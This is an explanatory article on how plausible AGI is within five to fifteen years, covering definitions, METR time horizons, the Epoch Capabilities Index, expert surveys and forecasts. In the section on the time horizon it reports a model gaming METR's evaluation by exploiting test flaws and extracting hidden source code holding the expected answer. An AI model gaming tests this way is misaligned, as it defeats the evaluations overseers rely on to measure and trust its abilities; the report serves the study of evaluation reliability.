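# AGI in five to fifteen years: how plausible it is, and whether AGI is a single threshold or a matter of degree

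## What AGI means and what a timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, unlike systems that do one thing well, such as playing chess. There is no generally accepted test for it. Published forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and much of that spread comes from forecasters using "AGI" to mean different events.

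### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He coined it for a book that Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, published in 2007. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

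The term AGI appealed to researchers who thought their field's goals had become too narrow. In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a reaction against projects like Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Researchers used the term to revive the older aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone with narrower goals.

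Definitions since then have set different bars. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, plus the ability to learn to solve problems the system had not met before. Their wording does not mention matching people, so a system could satisfy it and still perform worse than a competent clerk at most tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Such a system need not understand itself, but it has to outperform the people who do the work now. Many of them are specialists, and much valuable work happens on building sites and hospital wards. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, uses AGI for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The qualification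 matters because replacing most workers, unlike replacing remote workers, probably requires capable robots.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system that scored above the median on all ten would match the ordinary adult, which is a much lower standard than outperforming radiologists and tax lawyers at their own jobs.

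Definitions of AGI now mostly leave out physical tasks. Mitchell says that once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with doorknobs and laundry, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This narrower definition alone makes the predicted date earlier. Some researchers grade AGI by levels instead of setting a single threshold, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. Even "most or all cognitive work" can be interpreted in different ways, so a forecast means little unless the forecaster specifies what counts as AGI.

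### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. Careful forecasters give it as a probability distribution, which shows the chance that AI will have reached that level by each year. The median is the year when this chance reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2038 and her quartiles are 2031 and 2055. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2038, and a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2055 or never, but a headline would probably give her view as "AGI by 2038".

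Probability distributions for AGI's arrival date usually have a long right tail, since AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take a century. The most likely year is then earlier than the median, sometimes by several years. A scenario that follows the most likely course of events can therefore show AGI arriving before its author's median year.

A forecast's median year also depends on whether it assumes that AGI will arrive. Some forecasters estimate the chance that AGI will arrive before a certain date, such as 2100, and then give a median year assuming it does. If that chance is 80%, this conditional median is the year by which the unconditional probability of AGI reaches 40%. It is earlier than the unconditional median, and can be decades earlier if the probability rises slowly between 40% and 50%.

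Other forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, meaning no treaty, law or company decision that holds development back. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent AGI by then. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Comparing her 50% with someone else's unconditional forecast could therefore suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

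### The window, and two senses of "plausible"

Counting from December 2026, five to fifteen years means the period from the end of 2031 to the end of 2041. Calling AGI in that window plausible can mean that a sizeable share of the probability falls inside it, or that a reasonable forecaster could put the median there. Three more invented forecasters show how these claims differ.

| Forecaster | AGI by end of 2031 | AGI by end of 2041 | Share inside the window | Where the median falls |
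|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 85% | 25% | Before the window |
| Late | 10% | 35% | 25% | After the window |
| Divided | 45% | 55% | 10% | Inside the window |

The early and late forecasters each give the window one chance in four, though neither would choose it as a best guess. The divided forecaster's median falls inside the window, yet she thinks AGI is rather unlikely to arrive in those years. Her position is coherent because she may believe that present methods will either get there soon or stall until somebody has a new idea, at a date nobody can guess. The share of probability is an easier test to pass than the median, and it may be more useful for anyone planning for the 2030s. Placing both the median and a large share of the probability inside the window is a stronger claim than doing either alone.

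By late 2026, some critics think the five-to-fifteen-year window is too long and others think it is too short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects recent statements from people who now think it is much too long. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These statements were prompted by a METR study of 5 November, which found that AI was already speeding up development at the AI company Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the study moved many people towards shorter timelines (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which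 AI systems build better successors that then do the same faster). He adds that governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, or the estimates could be wrong. Mother Jones is more cautious, noting that most people even in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Forecasters whose medians lie near the middle of the century or beyond object that five to fifteen years is too soon, as do critics of the charts behind the short forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real research work is far messier than the benchmarks, and that the pieces of it AI reliably completes are much shorter. He disputes forecasts for the next year or two and does not show that the 2030s are too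 early, but his evidence, if correct, gives less reason to extrapolate rapid progress from benchmarks.

### The time horizon

Both camps argue largely over two measures, the more famous of which is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. They reasoned that AI agents fail more because they cannot string many steps together than because they lack skill at single steps, so a task's length should be a fair guide to its difficulty.

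METR starts with a set of software and research tasks that a computer can score. The original set ran from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research-engineering problems that give an expert a full day's work. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock, AI systems attempt the same ones, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each system's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the fitted probability of success is

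p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving for 80% gives a horizon of *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β. With β equal to 1, a system with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours has an 80% horizon of four. The choice of success rate therefore matters a good deal to how impressive the number looks, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for anyone who wants dependable work. The horizon also refers to human working time. An AI system with a sixteen-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

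Using the logarithm of task length assumes that multiplying the length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

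In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's site. The last figure is also secondhand, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
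|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

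At 80% success, Naam gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The intervals widen because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take sixteen hours or longer, so the best models have almost none left to fail, and the upper end of the curve is uncertain. METR called the Mythos result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and it considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable. METR researcher David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement is "extremely noisy."

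Cheating has also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

METR published a new capability update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that models are still weaker at work that calls for judgement. In one test, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

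Horizons measured on the new suite should be compared cautiously with those from the old one. The January change of suite was much smaller, but it still raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the original GPT-4's by 35%. The growth rate is steadier than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

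### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks wear out quickly: within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, and the next test uses a different scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put many benchmarks on one scale. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index in mathematics, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

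p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The ECI applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that successors to both leaders were out by 17 November, so the top score may already be higher.

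Epoch AI cautions that the evidence behind its index of general capability leans towards programming and mathematics, although a single score for general capability sounds closer to AGI than a measure of software tasks does. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has shown that one point stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on such a scale, as one degree does on a thermometer. The index can therefore rank models and still be a poor guide to how much better one is than another.

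Forecasters nonetheless use the ECI to estimate time horizons longer than METR's tasks can measure. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. At that rate, the sixteen-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would mean a little over three doublings, making the horizon roughly nine times as long. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can independently complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is an extrapolation, and no one has timed people on enough tasks of that length to check it.

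Neither scale includes a threshold for AGI, so a forecaster has to choose one before giving a date. Going from sixteen hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little under three and a half doublings. Going from sixteen hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven, so the wait is about twice as long if the doubling time stays constant.

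## What the published forecasts say

Most published dates for AGI come from heads of AI companies, surveys of AI researchers, experienced forecasters, or small teams that build their own models of AI progress. Their medians range from 2027 to 2116, and only one of the medians given below falls between the end of 2031 and the end of 2041.

### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2,778 responses it collected in October 2023. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives the main figures from the repeat survey. The survey has two questions about human-level AI. One is about high-level machine intelligence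 (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders every month, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the same institute, reported on a 2022 forecasting tournament.

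Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest dates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The company heads' forecasts in the table come from summaries in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* and Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast | Median against the window |
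|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies, January 2025 | AGI, not clearly defined | 2 to 5 years away | Before |
| Heads of AI companies, late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026 to 2029 | Before |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Before |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Probably before |
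| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system that meets four tests | Median September 2032 | Inside |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | Median 2042 | Just after |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | Median 2098 | After |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, median 2047 | After |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, median 2116 | After |
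| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | After |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | After |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | One system that meets four tests | Median 2046 | After |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | One system that meets four tests | Median 2060 | After |

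### A worked example

LEAP's figures need some arithmetic before anyone can compare them with the rest. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post refers instead to "top human performance", a higher bar.)

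The median expert put the first probability at 80%. Multiplying it by the conditional figures gives rough unconditional ones:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional median therefore lies between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 50%, 90% and 30% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives forecasts for 2050 of 25%, 72% and 28.5%, with a median of 28.5%. Pairing the same six answers differently can raise that median to 45%.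 We would need the individual responses to know which pairing is closest to the real panel.

LEAP's experts give about a 24% chance of AGI by the end of 2041, and less for the window from 2032 to 2041, because some of that 24% falls before 2032. Metaculus forecasters give the window a similar probability, although their median is about 25 years earlier. In October 2025, the quartiles on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) were October 2028 and June 2045, with a median of June 2033. Linear interpolation between those dates puts about 26% of the probability in the window. For the researchers surveyed in 2023, the same method gives about 19% for HLMI, using the 20% and 50% dates of 2031 and 2047 listed in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The three groups' medians are decades apart, but each group gives AGI in five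 to fifteen years roughly a one in five chance. They differ much more over how much probability to put before the window and how much after it.

LEAP and the AI Futures Project disagree more sharply about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions do not explain the gap. The project's date of 2027 is for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system might still be bad at other work, such as law. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and that is harder to achieve than AGI as LEAP defines it. Their figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Even if they thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of preventing such AI, their forecast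 would be roughly 18% to 33%, about what LEAP's experts give an easier event by 2039.

LEAP's median expert expects the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups expect AGI about twenty years after that. They evidently do not see reliably finishing a day's programming as a sign that AI will soon master every other desk job.

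Company heads give some of the earliest dates, often without saying what would count as success. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, a claim that can hardly be proved wrong. The hint was reported in a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to TechCrunch. His prediction is more specific and can be checked, though an AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI.

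### How the dates have moved

Researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between the 2016 survey, which gave 2061, and the 2022 survey, which gave 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar median, 2060, from a separate 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers. The median HLMI forecast then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Rewording did not cause the drop, since the 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 80,000 Hours concludes that its success surprised researchers as much as everyone else. The median for full automation also fell, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

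In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2025 the median had moved up to April 2030, five years away, but by October it had slipped back to June 2033, even though AI systems were improving. Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of the Metaculus page, lists a median of September 2032 for mid-March 2026.

When a median forecast moves, it is hard to know whether people changed their minds or different people answered. LEAP can distinguish the two because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Both groups raised their average ratings modestly, the experts from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

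The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most and the fastest. In August 2026 its forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed and were "slightly shorter". Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They say METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence, so the accuracy of their new forecasts depends heavily on whether that report is right.

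### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. Putting occupations so much later is hard to defend, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, or would be close to it. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

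The way AI Impacts presented the questions may be part of the cause. It told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when it asked about HLMI, but not when it asked about full automation. It also asked about specific jobs before asking about full automation, which may have made people think of hard cases. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people would go on doing anyway. But for both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs and tasks where being human is itself an advantage, which counts against that explanation. 80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents might not have thought very carefully.

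In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. Oddly, respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task, including AI research, by 2047.

Asking for a year or for a probability matters as well. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski's tables show what the median respondent said:

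| Question about HLMI in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% said 2043, but those asked to give probabilities for particular years did not reach 50% until 2063. The published median of 2047 combines both groups, so it depends partly on how the survey's designers chose to word the question.

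The 2022 tournament produced a still larger discrepancy among superforecasters. Their median date of 2060 was for a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play or less. In a follow-up survey soon afterwards, the institute asked about AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or to transform the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a median probability of 13% by 2070. More of them answered the follow-up, which offered no incentive for accuracy, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that many of them could imagine a machine passing all four tests well before it could take over the work people do.

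Under an undemanding definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% said AGI already exists or expected it by about the end of 2031, before the five-to-fifteen-year period begins. The sample is small, and 66% is the share of respondents, not the probability of AGI by that date.

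LEAP's organisers made a related mistake in 2025. They had asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as the probability of the scenario. A critic objected, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that nobody had asked the panelists for a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderately fast and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report, but Wladawsky-Berger's summary in December still described the figure as a 23% chance. For the 2026 question about AGI, panelists do give a probability, but it is still a probability about the panel's verdict. If AGI arrived and most panelists refused to recognise it, the forecast would count as wrong.

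### The scatter behind a median

Researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about HLMI much more than a median suggests. Of those who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, about 15% said within seven years (by 2030) and another 15% said 50 years or more (2073 or later). Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

Averaging the years would not help, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000, while the median was 70. AI Impacts avoids this problem by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead, and combined the answers on tasks and occupations because he regards them as two wordings of one question.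 He got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is not confident that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that any summary should show the disagreement. In his version, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while another put it near certainty. Few answers were therefore close to the median, and a small change in the sample could move it a long way. Answers on HLMI also varied widely, but without such a clear split.

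Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the later date for full automation, so the HLMI date has become the survey's best-known result.

LEAP's experts also disagree. A quarter of the panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave at most a 30% chance.

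### What each group can know

Company heads can see systems that nobody outside their companies has used, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though still too optimistic. But they also need to raise money and recruit staff, and people who doubted that AGI was near would be less likely to found a company to build it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing down. These statements suggest that they take their forecasts seriously, although calling a product dangerously powerful can also be good advertising.

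The AI Futures Project shows its reasoning in more detail than anyone else in the table, and it does not sell AI. However, its few members came to the subject because they thought AGI might arrive soon. They also campaign for a pause in development, and a date of 2027 makes that case more urgent. Nothing suggests that they skew their figures, but their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected forecasters would be. They warned that they had published the November update quickly and that the modelling might contain errors.

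Published researchers understand the technology and are less obviously self-selected. But most have never practised forecasting, and expertise in one type of algorithm is little help in judging how fast a whole field will move. Their inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations suggest that many had no settled view before AI Impacts asked. The sample may also be biased in more than one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues it drew names from.

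Having too few company researchers among the respondents would probably make the median forecast later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Only 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. In the 2023 survey, the team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents' backgrounds were fairly representative of those invited, but it doesn't show whether people who expected AGI soon were more likely to respond. The 2024 answers are also almost two years old, so they don't reflect anything that has happened since.

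Superforecasters are good at turning evidence into probabilities, but their accuracy has been tested only on questions about events a few months or years away. No one knows whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented technology that may be decades away. Good forecasters' estimates also seem to differ a lot depending on their knowledge of AI or interest in it. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record that had studied AI much more closely, gave a similar chance by about 2029. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of the gap. The rest could be because studying AI makes forecasts more accurate, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to study it.

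Metaculus has the same problem, because people choose which questions to answer and those interested in AI choose this one. 80,000 Hours also considers Metaculus's definition of AGI both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires robotics capabilities, which are lagging, so AI could take over most remote jobs without meeting it. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

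These groups do not reach their views independently. Hadshar's account of the 2022 tournament quotes teams that cited the Metaculus median, the AI Impacts survey and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts as reasons for their own forecasts. One team argued that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer to people who had thought hard about the question. When several groups move their dates earlier at about the same time, some may be responding to each other as well as to progress in AI.

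## The case that AGI is less than five years away

People who expect AGI before the end of 2031 argue mainly from trends. AI capability has risen steadily for years, the rise got steeper in 2024, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. A straight extrapolation would therefore underestimate future progress, they argue, because it leaves out the help each generation of AI gives to the researchers building the next.

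Anthropic has given one of the earliest dates, forecasting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this in *Machines of Loving Grace* as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, tried to make the forecast testable and judged it unlikely to come true. Others now hold views similar to Anthropic's. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. He used to head safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

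### The steeper trend since 2024

On METR's original trend line, for models released from 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. With its larger task suite of January 2026, METR got a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

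They used the horizon to forecast an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought this would take from three years of working time to one. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in spring 2026, so a working year of 2,000 hours was nine doublings away. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it reaches a working year on these dates:

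| Basis for the rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | Early 2031 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | Mid-2029 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times | Spring 2029 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Mid-2028 |

Even the slowest rate gives an automated coder before the end of 2031, though such a system might still be poor at law or medicine. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the automated coder was mid-2028, earlier than a constant four-month doubling time would give, because his team's model allows the doubling time to shorten.

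The choice of tasks affects these rates. For models since 2024, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days, compared with 89 on the new one. METR's confidence interval for the rate since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and over nine doublings the two ends differ by 16 months. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. At four months per doubling, a horizon two or three times shorter delays a forecast by only four to six months, provided the gap stays the same size. Redwood Research sees no sign of it growing quickly, whereas Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the gap between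 real work and the extrapolations is widening every month.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

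A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data only (up to June 2024 for the capabilities index), measured the prediction error over the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. It also left out observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted clearly better than the single straight line.

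The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. They started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

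Epoch AI's result is good evidence that the trend steepened, but weaker evidence that it will keep steepening. A single change in training methods would produce a jump followed by a steeper straight line. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, while it was a small part of their budgets, but they cannot do so indefinitely. Some curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A test of six-month predictions provides little basis for choosing between curves that differ mainly after several years.

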